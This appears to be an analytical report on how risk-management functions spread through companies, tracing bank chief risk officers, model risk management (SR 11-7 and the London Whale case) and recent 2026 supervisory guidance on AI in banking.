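Once a breach is public, other companies can learn from it without suffering one themselves. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, studied companies that had not been breached but had a peer that was. These companies went on to report fewer material weaknesses in their internal controls, meaning flaws in the checks on financial reporting that are serious enough to let a major error through. This result also held when Ashraf counted only IT weaknesses. The companies were also more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management.

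Reported weaknesses could fall because controls improved or because people looked less hard for problems. The second explanation is unlikely here, because a breach at a peer should make auditors and managers more suspicious, which would raise the number of weaknesses they find. Companies in the same industry also face the same new threats and rules at the same time, and Ashraf's statistical controls may not remove every shared influence. Still, the findings are the best support so far for the sector version of the claim, in which a company acts after an incident elsewhere in its industry. The detail about a security expert in top management is especially useful, because the post of CISO could have spread this way without each company having a disaster of its own.

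Auditors are one way that lessons from a breach reach other companies. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2025) finds that auditors learn from breaches at some of their clients, and that clients whose auditors improve their testing of IT controls are less likely to suffer a breach. *Cyber-security Incidents and Audit Quality* (Rosati et al., 2020) compared breached companies with similar unbreached ones and found improvements in four common measures of audit quality, which suggests that auditors also pay more attention to the breached company itself. A large audit firm has hundreds of clients, so a lesson from one can reach many others within a year or so. However, auditors of financial statements test the computer systems that affect the accounts, and a chatbot that answers questions about parcels mostly doesn't affect them.

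Peer effects could also mean that Bana and colleagues' hiring study understates how much breaches increase security hiring. If unbreached companies hire security staff after a competitor's breach, the study's comparison group has responded to breaches too, and the 2.1 points measure only how much more the victim responds than its peers. A small gap between victims and non-victims could therefore mean that breaches have little effect, or that they affect both groups. The researchers addressed part of this problem by repeating their analysis of service companies without the information sector, because IT suppliers may hire when their customers suffer a breach. The results were similar.

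In nuclear power, one company's accident changed the whole American industry. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the American electricity companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every operator joined, including those whose plants had never had a serious accident. The institute sends experienced engineers, many of them on loan from other operators, to inspect each plant, and reports the results to the operator's chief executive. It also collects reports of faults and near misses and shares them with its members.

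That last task was a response to a specific failure. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which used a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators also misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered before any damage occurred. An engineer at the manufacturer urged it to warn its other customers, but the warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island when their valve stuck 18 months later. The industry had the information it needed but acted on it only after an accident that was on national television.

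The companies created the institute partly because of the threat of regulation. A presidential commission investigated the accident and urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and the companies knew that Congress or the nuclear regulator might impose something harsher. The case is therefore hard to assign to either the sector version or the legal version. The institute went further than the law required, but its members might not have built it without the threat of regulation.

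Cooperation was easier in the nuclear industry than it will be for most companies that use AI. There were only a few dozen operators, and most were local monopolies, so a company could show its faults to the others without losing customers to them. They also shared a reputation, since another meltdown anywhere might have closed every plant in the country. By contrast, if one retailer's chatbot misleads a shopper, the shopper can buy from a rival, which gains from the failure. The closest parallel to the nuclear operators is probably a group of companies that run their services on the same AI model, because a fault in one company's system is likely to be present in the others, as the valve problem was at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island.

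## How chief risk officers spread in banks before and after 2008

Most of the largest American commercial banks appointed a chief risk officer (CRO) before the 2008 financial crisis. A CRO oversees risk across the whole company, not just in its lending or its trading. Banks set up board risk committees, groups of directors who oversee the company's risks, mostly after the crisis, when they also gave their existing CROs more authority.

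### The first CROs

Most accounts name James Lam as the first CRO. He took the title in 1993 at GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric. Power (2005), in *Organizational responses to risk*, traces the idea to a comparison with the chief information officer.

Banks began appointing chief risk officers as their business became more varied. A history of the job in American Banker, a trade newspaper, starts in the 1970s and 1980s, when policymakers lifted the limits on the interest that banks could pay depositors. Until then, banks mainly worried that borrowers wouldn't repay, and a chief credit officer dealt with that. Once deposit rates could move, banks also hired asset-liability managers to watch the gap between what they paid depositors and what they earned on loans. In the 1990s, banks expanded into mortgage banking and other fee-earning businesses, which brought risks that neither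 job covered.

First Tennessee, a regional bank, made Susan Bies its first chief risk officer (CRO) in 1995. Bies had been its chief financial officer and later became a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, which also supervises banks. Despite her title, she dealt mostly with operational risk, such as staff errors and system failures, and the chief credit officer and the asset-liability manager did not report to her.

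The largest banks followed slowly at first, then quickly. American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (2007) gives counts for the 25 largest commercial banking companies. Around 1997, only five had a senior executive whose responsibility for risk went beyond loans, and another twelve had a chief credit officer at that level. The number with a CRO rose from seven around 2002 to 19 by the end of 2006.

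Twelve of the 25 added a CRO within about five years, and these were mostly very profitable years for banks. This fits poorly with the version of the claim in which a company acts only after a loss of its own. Midsize banks began to follow in the early to mid-2000s, but the role was still unfamiliar to many bankers in 2008. Nancy Foster, who became the first CRO of the lender CIT Group in 2007, had to explain the job to people inside and outside the company.

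### Why banks appointed CROs before a rule required it

A shock outside banking accounts for some of the growth. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened financial reporting and internal controls at all listed companies. According to *Risk Management Strength and Financial Disclosure Quality* (Bailey and Filzen, 2020), the Act didn't require a CRO but made audit committees responsible for discussing how the company assessed and managed risk. The sociologist Kim Pernell, who studied CROs with Dobbin for *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), told Newswise that bank chief executives responded to such laws by promoting risk experts to show that they were complying.

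Sarbanes–Oxley can't be the whole explanation, because many companies announced senior risk officers before it became law in July 2002. Pagach and Warr (2008), in *The Characteristics of Firms that Hire Chief Risk Officers*, searched news reports for each listed company's first announcement of a senior risk officer. They found 138 usable announcements between 1992 and 2005, many of them from financial companies and utilities. The announcements cluster between 1999 and 2002.

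International standards and guidance also pushed banks toward appointing CROs. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. According to *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, the second version of those standards, Basel II, required banks to have a firm-wide framework for managing risk, with models to measure it. In 2004 COSO, a body that publishes guidance on internal controls, issued a framework that treated risk management as part of strategy and a matter for the board. The CRO was an obvious candidate to run these frameworks.

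J.H. Caldwell, a consultant at Deloitte, told American Banker in 2007 that regulators had "pushed and prodded" banks for at least a decade to join up their risk management. This pressure seems to have had an effect. The five big investment banks (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns) answered to a different regulator, and none of them named a CRO among its senior executives in its annual filing in early 2007, though they had people with broad responsibility for risk in less senior posts. Investment banks differed from commercial banks in other ways, including what Caldwell called a trader's mentality, so supervision may explain only part of the gap. Still, the comparison suggests that supervisors can get companies to create a post in good years, without a crisis or a formal rule.

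Investors had a more commercial motive. A bank that adds up its risks across departments may find that some offset each other, and it can argue for holding less capital, which raises the return to shareholders. Pagach and Warr found that companies with more institutional shareholders, such as pension and mutual funds, were more likely to appoint a CRO. An investor who wants a CRO so that the bank can hold less capital isn't asking it to take less risk, and Dobbin reports that banks' holdings of complex new derivatives rose sharply after many of them appointed CROs.

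Pagach and Warr also checked whether companies were simply yielding to pressure. They reasoned that if regulators or industry fashion were the only cause, companies that appointed a CRO should look financially much like others in the same industry. In fact, the companies that appointed one were larger, had more debt and had less predictable cash flows. Banks with thinner capital were also more likely to appoint one. This roughly fits the economics of security spending, since a company with more to lose should buy more protection. Companies whose market value had grown strongly in the previous year were less likely to appoint a CRO, which suggests that disappointing results prompted some of the other appointments. The finding about size needs more caution, because reporters write more about large companies and the researchers could count only appointments that made the news.

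Some banks just copied others. In 2006 the chief executive of Rodney Sloan's bank had "been reading about" risk management and asked whether Sloan would like to run it. Sloan was interested but knew nothing about the subject. Imitation can spread a title quickly because a company can adopt one with little effort.

Many early CRO titles meant little. Kevin Blakely, a former CRO who ran the Risk Management Association, a bankers' group, told American Banker that banks usually gave the title to the chief credit officer, who might know almost nothing about interest rates or compliance. Clifford Rossi, who became CRO of Citigroup's consumer lending division in 2004, recalls in Smith Brain Trust's *The Rise of the Oft-Misunderstood CRO* (2017) that some banks made the CRO responsible for only some of their risks. Bankers called Rossi's team "the business prevention unit," and the CRO often reported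 to the chief financial officer, which Rossi calls a clear conflict.

The spread of chief risk officers before 2008 therefore fits the substance version of the claim, in which titles come first and power later, better than it fits the other three versions.

### What changed after the crisis began

The investment banks announced new heads of risk within weeks of their first large losses. Mortgage investments began to fail in the summer of 2007. In September, Merrill Lynch named a CRO, and Lehman, which went bankrupt a year later, said its chief financial officer would become global head of risk management, reporting to the chief executive.

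A crisis can also delay a risk function. Sloan had begun building a system for anticipating risks across the bank, but spent most of the next few years on bad loans and on checking that the bank had enough capital. Sloan said planning for something that might never happen was "definitely on the back burner."

Bailey and Filzen provide yearly figures for the wider industry. They searched the shareholder documents and news releases of 200 American banks and insurers.

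| | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a CRO | 41% | 62% |
| Had a board risk committee | 11% | 57% |

In 2005, the share of banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) was already about two-thirds of its 2015 level, while the share with a risk committee was only about a fifth. Both shares rose sharply in 2009 and 2010, committees more than CROs, and Bailey and Filzen attribute the surge to the crisis. The sample changes over time, since the 200 companies supply only about 153 observations a year on average. If a bank without a CRO fails or sells itself to a rival, the percentage of banks with one rises even though no bank has appointed one. Such exits probably don't explain the fivefold rise in committees, but they could explain a few percentage points of the rise in CROs.

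The Dodd–Frank Act of July 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, required listed banking groups with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) checked the filings of 94 listed groups to see which already complied. Of the 52 with assets above $10 billion in both 2010 and 2014, 38 had a risk committee when the Act became law. Of the 23 above $50 billion in both years, 19 had a chief risk officer.

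Having a CRO before the Dodd-Frank Act was signed does not mean that a bank built its risk function voluntarily, because the signing came almost three years after the financial crisis began. A bank that appointed its CRO in 1998 and one that did so in spring 2010 both count among the 19 large banks that had a CRO by then. The second may have been reacting to its own losses, to the failure of Lehman, or to the bill Congress was debating.

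American Banker's 2007 count suggests there was little room for a wave of new CRO appointments between the end of 2006 and mid-2010. It found a CRO at 19 of the 25 largest commercial banks (76%) at the end of 2006, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues found one at 19 of 23 large groups (83%) in mid-2010. The two lists only partly overlap, because mergers and failures removed several banks and the later list includes Goldman Sachs, which had no CRO at senior executive level in early 2007. The definitions also differ. Balasubramanyan and colleagues count any executive with "risk" in the title, while American Banker looked for responsibility across the whole company. Even so, most of the 19 groups with a CRO in 2010 were probably early adopters.

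Risk committees, by contrast, appear to have spread rapidly between 2005 and 2010. In 2005, 11% of financial companies had one, compared with 73% of the larger banking groups in 2010. Size alone can't explain so large a difference, and Bailey and Filzen date the surge to the same years. Many of the 38 committees were probably less than three years old when the law arrived.

Share prices are weaker evidence. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks that had a CRO or risk committee by July 2010 with banks that didn't. The two groups' share prices were about equally volatile before the crisis, but the first group's were more volatile during it. The banks that the crisis hit hardest may have set up committees in response, or large, complicated banks may have had these bodies earlier and lost more money anyway.

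All these counts depend on what qualifies as a CRO. An earlier study of American banks included chief credit officers and chief compliance officers with company-wide duties, a choice Balasubramanyan and colleagues criticize. By that definition, every bank in the sample had a CRO by 2008.

### From law to rule

The Fed introduced the CRO requirement in the detailed rules it had to write under Dodd–Frank, which didn't mention CROs. The Basel Committee had included the role in its governance principles in 2010, and in December 2011 the Fed proposed making it compulsory for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. It issued the final rule in March 2014. Those groups had to comply by January 1, 2015, and groups with between $10 billion and $50 billion, which needed only a risk committee, by July 1 of that year. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold for committees to $50 billion,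 so many midsize banks no longer have to keep theirs.

Of the 23 largest banking groups, 19 already had a CRO in July 2010, seventeen months before the Fed proposed its rule. At most, they were anticipating the rule or responding to their supervisors. The law directly forced only the other four to appoint a CRO, and only 14 of the 52 groups that needed a risk committee to create one. Balasubramanyan and colleagues acknowledge that even some of these might have acted without the law. In this case, legal compulsion explains roughly the last quarter of adopters, but not the rest.

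The rules had more influence on the standards that CROs and risk committees had to meet. A committee had to stand alone, be chaired by an independent director, include at least one risk management expert and meet at least once a quarter. According to Bank Director's *Do risk committees and chief risk officers make banks safer*, the Fed's proposal also called for committees to set risk limits for each line of business and ensure that managers kept to them. A CRO needed relevant experience and had to report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Rossi thinks this gave CROs "the air cover that was missing," because they could now take a problem to the directors without fear of retribution from other executives.

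Mark Beasley, an accounting professor at North Carolina State University, told American Banker that after being criticized for failing to oversee management, directors wanted someone whose job was to watch risk. Some banks that already had a chief risk officer (CRO) replaced that person. A count of CRO titles would not change when a bank replaced a weak CRO with a strong one.

The role also spread to banks that the rule never covered. American Banker interviewed CROs at banks with between $2.4 billion and $7 billion in assets, far below the $50 billion threshold. In the Cleveland Fed's sample, eight banks grew past the $10 billion threshold for committees between 2010 and 2014, and four of them already had a committee in 2010. Supervisors examine small banks too and can tell them what they want without a rule, so these banks may not have acted entirely by choice. Still, the function reached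 companies that had no legal duty to create it, which is one of the signs that would support the sector version.

### Companies outside finance

Most companies that use AI aren't banks. The recession after the crisis hurt companies in every industry, but few people blamed it on the risk management of retailers or manufacturers, and Dodd–Frank's requirements didn't apply to them. In 2017 Rossi said that other industries had yet to follow banking, and noted that Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had just suffered an enormous data breach, didn't have a CRO.

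The longest record comes from a yearly survey by North Carolina State University and the AICPA, the professional association of American accountants. Organizations report whether they have a CRO or an equivalent senior executive, and whether they have a complete process for enterprise risk management, which means handling all major risks together instead of department by department. The figures up to 2024 come from Beasley and Branson (2024), *The State of Risk Oversight*, and the 2025 figures come from Journal of Accountancy's *Few companies strategically using risk management*.

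| Year | Complete process | CRO or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9% | 18% |
| 2012 | 23% | 38% |
| 2014 | 25% | 31% |
| 2016 | 25% | 32% |
| 2019 | 31% | 50% |
| 2022 | 33% | 44% |
| 2024 | 37% | 48% |
| 2025 | 35% | 45% |

The share of organizations with complete processes rose fastest just after the financial crisis, by 14 points in the first three years and 12 in the next thirteen. The crisis may have made directors in other industries nervous, which would fit the sector version if a "sector" can be as large as the whole economy. But the survey is weak evidence for this. The share with a chief risk officer fell from 38% to 31% between 2012 and 2014, probably because different organizations answered, not because so many abolished the post in two years. Even a random sample of 273, the number of respondents in 2025, would have a margin of error of about six points either way.

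The respondents aren't a random sample, either. NC State ERM Initiative's *The State of Risk Oversight* (2025) warns that those who choose to answer may differ from those who don't. In 2024, 20% of respondents were themselves CROs. Organizations with a CRO are surely easier to reach on this subject, so the share of ordinary companies with one is probably well below 45%.

More than a quarter of the respondents work in finance, so the totals also overstate what other companies have done. Without the 109 financial organizations, about 40% of the 2024 respondents have a CRO or equivalent, compared with 67% in finance. The gap in complete processes is much smaller, at about 35% outside finance and 42% within it. If the answers are reliable, a crisis and a mandate did more to spread the title than the complete process. But people at banks may set a higher standard for "complete" because examiners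 test their answers.

The remaining companies have adopted risk management without a mandate, but slowly and incompletely. In the 2025 survey, only 36% of respondents said that unexpected events at their own organization had "mostly" or "extensively" made senior executives pay more attention to risk management, and 18% said the same of events at competitors. The earlier arithmetic about the unsure company also suggests that a company's own surprises would matter more than its competitors'.

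AICPA's *Rising Risk Complexity Outpaces Organizations' Strategic Readiness* (2026), the latest survey, reports that 74% of 331 executives surveyed in the second quarter of 2026 said their organization had faced a significant operational surprise in the previous five years. Only 30% called their organization's risk oversight mature or robust, so at least 44% reported a surprise but did not rate their oversight that highly. Many of these surprises may have been events that no risk function would have prevented, such as a new tariff or the failure of a supplier, and the executives were rating their own organizations. Still, if incidents reliably forced companies to build risk functions, the two figures should be closer together.

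Respondents give mundane reasons for the slow progress. In 2025, 41% named competing priorities as a barrier, 41% named a lack of resources, and 29% said that people didn't see the value. A company would give roughly these answers whether it had weighed the cost and decided to wait or had never done the calculation.

In 2025, 63% of organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue had a complete process, compared with 24% of smaller ones. A small retailer that wants someone to oversee its chatbot will therefore probably have no risk department to give the job to, and will have to start with an IT manager or a lawyer who already has other work.

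## How bank supervisors created model risk management

Supervisors pressed banks to appoint chief risk officers, but they played a much larger part in creating model risk management. This is the existing practice most similar to an AI risk function, because it aims to stop people from trusting a computer's answer more than they should. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, described most of the practice in May 2000, eight years before the worst of the financial crisis.

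### How the function works

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be someone's judgment, but the output has to be a number. A bank's method for using mortgage applicants' income and debts to estimate how likely they are to default is a model under this definition. A rule that rejects every applicant under 18 isn't a model, because it doesn't apply any such theory.

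The bank keeps an inventory of all its models and what each one is for. It needs this list to see how errors spread, because one model often uses another's output. The mortgage model, for example, may rely on a house-price forecast from a separate model, and an error in that forecast affects everything that uses it.

Next the bank ranks the models. The current American guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), bases a model's importance on its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. The bank also considers how complex the model is and how many assumptions it needs. A model that affects $40 billion of mortgages deserves a thorough examination. A model that predicts coffee demand in the staff canteen only needs to stay on the list, as long as the bank notices if somebody starts using it for something else.

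Then somebody who didn't build the model validates it. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000) describes three procedures: reviewing the model's logic, comparing it with other models, and comparing its predictions with what later happened. For the mortgage model, a validator might ask whether data from years of rising house prices are much use for predicting defaults in a slump. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank should adjust or replace it.

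The OCC asked for the same checks on models bought from vendors. Some bankers thought this was unnecessary because the products had "met the market test", but the OCC reported that banks that checked them often found material errors. A retailer makes the same mistake if it assumes a chatbot is sound because it is popular.

As best practice, the OCC's bulletin also called for validators to document their tests before a model went into use, and for internal audit to confirm that no model had gone live without the validators' formal approval. This gave validators a veto, so it was a substantive measure. The 2026 guidance is looser. It generally puts validation before first use, but allows a bank with an urgent business need to start sooner if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely.

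Supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for criticism that leads to changes. Under the 2011 guidance, it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the model's launch lacks the incentive to object, one who doesn't know enough statistics won't find the flaw, and one whom the head of mortgages can ignore has no influence. The Federal Reserve and OCC also explained that a bank can't leave the job to the people who use the model because they are less likely to question a result that favors them.

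Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model, partly because people keep changing it. The OCC warned in 2000 that a modest change to an assumption could hide trading losses or a breach of a risk limit, and that senior managers would probably not notice. It recommended allowing changes only at set times and after independent review.

Finally, the results go to senior managers and the board, who oversee the whole process. The OCC noted that decision makers often mistake a model's estimate of risk for the worst case, when the bank could lose far more. A useful report would therefore explain what the important models can't predict and list any in use that haven't passed their tests.

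### From the OCC's bulletin to SR 11-7

The OCC issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997. Three years later it turned to all financial models, in response to incidents but not a crisis. It had seen several cases in which decision makers relied on wrong estimates or read too much into a model's results, which seriously hurt their banks' profits and reputations. It had seen many more in which only luck prevented a large loss.

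A supervisor is well placed to learn from such cases because it sees near misses at hundreds of banks, most of them never reported in the press, while each bank sees mainly its own. A bank whose models had caused no trouble might sensibly have waited, like the unsure company in the earlier calculation, but the OCC did not need to wait.

Some banks had good model controls before the OCC asked for them. The OCC's bulletin repeatedly cites best practice, such as comparing predicted and actual mortgage repayments every month and showing senior managers the result. The OCC seems to have collected the habits of the more careful banks and asked the others to copy them.

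Other supervisors took up the subject before the crisis. An article by the FDIC (2005), which insures bank deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, described a framework with model inventories, validation, internal audit and board oversight, but still named the OCC's bulletin as the primary source of formal guidance. At a workshop in February 2006, an OCC speaker called validation "critically dependent on expertise, and costly" and said the agency was already examining banks for it. The agency's head, John Dugan, expected the Basel II capital rules to make validation more important, according to a news release by the OCC (2006).

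In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC replaced the nine-page bulletin with 21 pages of guidance. They said the main change was to extend its scope from validation to everything a bank does with a model, including how the bank builds it, who may use it and who can restrict its use. They told all banks to bring their policies into line with the guidance, but thought many might already have a large portion of the practices in place.

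### How guidance became staff and budgets

The pressure to hire validators came from examiners, the supervisors' staff who inspect banks. Neither document specified how many a bank needed. In 2000 the OCC had called relying on unvalidated models to manage risk potentially "an unsafe and unsound practice", the legal ground for formal action by a bank supervisor. Examiners could ask to see the inventory, pick a model and ask who had tested it. They brought in the agency's own quantitative experts, which made a vague answer risky. Examiners can put a serious weakness in writing and expect the bank to fix it by a deadline. A bank with too few qualified people can do that only by hiring staff or paying consultants.

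The guidance implies a budget. Suppose a bank has 600 models, each needs validation every three years, and a validation takes one person six weeks. That is 1,200 weeks of work a year, or about 27 full-time validators at 45 weeks each. If the bank ranks 400 of the models as unimportant and spends one week validating each of those, it needs about 12 validators. The ranking saves 15 salaries whether or not it is honest, so examiners have reason to check it as well as the tests.

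The Fed soon gained another way to press banks to improve their models. In its annual stress tests, large banks use models to forecast their losses in a severe recession. For several years the Fed could reject a bank's plan to pay dividends if its forecasting was weak, as it did with Citigroup in 2014. Directors cared a great deal about dividends, so this gave those who had cared little about validation a reason to take it seriously.

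Banks rarely publish the number of validators they employ or the share of their models they have tested, so it is hard to say how much the teams grew, and a before-and-after comparison like the one for chief risk officers isn't possible. There is indirect evidence that banks took the guidance seriously. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency had to clarify in 2025 that its guidance didn't require community banks to validate their models every year. Some small banks or their examiners had presumably been treating annual validation as a requirement.

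### The London Whale

JPMorgan had a model review group when one of its models failed in 2012, nine months after SR 11-7. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, had built up huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called the man who placed the trades the London Whale. The positions lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

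The office measured its risk by value at risk (VaR), in this case an estimate of the daily loss that the bank should exceed on only about one day in 20. In January 2012 the positions pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for several days. At the end of that month the office switched to a new VaR model, and its reported risk fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, according to a 2013 US Senate subcommittee report. The breach disappeared, although the positions were no safer, and the traders kept adding to them.

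JPMorgan's own task force found that the new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. To measure how much a rate had moved, one spreadsheet mistakenly divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, it would give 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. This made the market look about half as volatile as it was. The task force couldn't tell how much of the fall in VaR came from this mistake and how much from the new method.

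The model review group had approved the model after requiring only limited testing against past results. It didn't compare the new model's figures with the old one's, because it expected the more sophisticated model to be more accurate. The OCC had recommended both checks in 2000, and either might have shown that something was wrong. The reviewers also knew that the spreadsheets were a weakness, but they accepted the office's promise to automate the process, and the office didn't keep it.

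The case closely fits the supervisors' warnings. A change to a model removed a breach of a risk limit, and the people who used the model had no reason to complain about a lower risk figure. JPMorgan had a review group with the right to refuse approval, but its review wasn't rigorous enough to justify a refusal. Even a perfect model might not have prevented the loss, because managers already had many other warnings. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012.

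In January 2013 the OCC ordered JPMorgan to improve its model risk management, and regulators fined the bank about $920 million later that year. JPMorgan's model risk function developed under guidance and became stricter after the bank suffered a loss of its own.

### How much came from the crisis

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a 2026 opinion article in American Banker, traces SR 11-7 to 2008, when banks relied on models that badly underestimated how losses would pile up under stress. The timing makes this plausible, but the introduction to the 2011 guidance doesn't mention the crisis. It cites the growing use of models, new capital rules and supervisors' experience over "the past several years", which must include 2008.

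Nearly all the parts of the function had been described in writing by 2005. The crisis probably added the Fed's backing, a wider scope and examiners who were more willing to insist on it. The chief risk officer role developed in much the same way, gaining much of its authority only after the position existed. The FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance only in 2017, with no banking crisis in between to prompt it.

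This history counts against the part of the legal version of the claim that says a crisis must come first. Banks seem to have needed pressure, though most came under it before anyone could see what they would have done alone. But that pressure followed scattered losses and near misses, and it came as guidance rather than law. Ordinary companies have no equivalent of the OCC, with access to every competitor's near misses and the right to ask about them.

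### The 2026 guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI

On April 17, 2026, the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Fed expects the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers smaller banks only if their use of models is unusually widespread or complex, or if they do business beyond ordinary community banking. The definition of a model now covers only "complex" methods and excludes simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it applied statistics, but a bank could easily overlook the spreadsheet that contained the mistake.

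A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks such as making a payment, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, so it applies if the bank's mortgage model uses machine learning to estimate the chance of default, but not if a large language model reads the application and recommends a decision.

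The 2011 guidance arguably excluded systems that write text too, because its definition of a model required a number as output. But the supervisors added that qualitative methods outside the definition should still go through "a rigorous control process". The 2026 footnote lets a bank's own risk management determine the appropriate controls.

The guidance also lost force for the models it does cover. Failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. An examiner who finds an untested model can no longer criticize the bank for the missing test alone. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop other recent policies that make it harder to criticize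 banks, saying they could hinder oversight of risks from AI.

The three agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request collects views but sets no standards. In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) still described the federal agencies as having spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

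Examiners were still asking about these systems. In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a Reuters report that OCC and Fed staff were asking whether banks could shut their AI systems down, whether the systems could reach data they shouldn't, and whether vendors' subcontractors met the bank's standards. By October, three American regulators were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The June report described the questions as a way for supervisors to learn how banks use AI, but the questions also give a bank that can't say how it would shut a system down a reason to find out before the next visit.

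The OCC alone issued the most concrete document, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework for its examiners on November 4. The OCC adopted the term "super intelligence" from an executive order and uses it for roughly what earlier documents call AI. The OCC (2026) says that the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and that examiners should judge a system by the consequences of failure rather than by how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

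*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, includes all seven parts of a working AI risk function, among them a complete inventory, accountable owners, approval before deployment and arrangements for suspending a system. But almost every item is something a bank "may" do, and the firm notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards. The OCC also told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a bank could naturally give the work to its existing model risk team but could just as easily leave it unassigned.

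Other bodies are working on the same gap. The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (Randall, 2026) describes 12 draft sound practices from the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, which the Fed helped to develop. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in July that practices suited to large banks with complex AI would be wrong for smaller ones with simple uses. Federal agencies are also consulting on new third-party risk guidance, according to a November 2026 Federal Reserve notice. That guidance could matter a great deal if it covers AI, since banks buy most of their generative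 AI from vendors.

### Britain and Canada

Supervisors in Britain and Canada chose to include AI in their model risk rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published principles in May 2023 that took effect a year later. Their definition of a model allows qualitative output, so a system that writes text isn't automatically excluded. A named senior manager must take responsibility for the whole model risk framework. The principles apply to banks with permission to set their capital using their own models, and most of these banks are large.

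Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its model risk management guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model and applies to insurers as well as banks, in proportion to their size and risk.

Generative AI is hard to validate even when model risk rules cover it. A bank can't properly review a large language model's logic when the vendor won't reveal the training data, and the model may change during the year. The bank can still check outputs, for example by comparing a sample of a chatbot's answers with the bank's actual loan terms. A Canadian bank will therefore probably rely on outcome tests and monitoring. Some banks may simply fill in forms designed for statistical models, which would be symbolic.

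### What the exclusion does to large banks

Large American banks are better placed than almost any other company to build an AI risk function because they already have a model inventory, validators and an approval process. This means they have already paid most of the fixed cost that can make doing nothing sensible for other companies. They should therefore extend the function to chatbots and agents even without a rule, and if many don't, that would be strong evidence that companies need to be compelled.

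There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. The American Banker article, though critical, accepts that rigidly applying rules written for statistical models was slowing careful deployment. It objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks must still deal with the risks, and the footnote supports that reading.

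The exclusion will probably do harm by making validation harder to fund. For 15 years a head of model risk who wanted another validator could tell the finance department that examiners would ask about untested models. Examiners can still ask about a chatbot, but no standard now backs their questions, so that argument is weaker. The exclusion also means that a bank can move a lending decision out of the guidance by replacing a statistical model with a language model, even though the new system is harder to check. The OCC's focus on consequences reduces this problem for the banks it supervises, but the Fed and the FDIC supervise many others.

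From May 2027, Canada's start date, researchers could compare large Canadian and American banks that use language models for the same job. They could ask who tests the system, how many staff do that work and how often those staff have refused approval. If the American banks do as much as the Canadian ones, supervisors' questions and the banks' own interests are enough to get the work done. The comparison will be imperfect because several large Canadian banks own American ones and may run a single process for both countries.

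## Whether risk functions reduce risk, and whether they last

If risk functions don't prevent losses, a company that builds one only after a disaster has lost little by waiting. Most of the evidence comes from banks, because listed banks report who oversees risk and their daily share prices reflect how risky investors think they are. Researchers who measured the strength of banks' risk functions have mostly found that banks with stronger ones had lower risk. Those who recorded only whether a bank had a chief risk officer (CRO) or a board risk committee have mostly found no benefit, and one group found more risk-taking.

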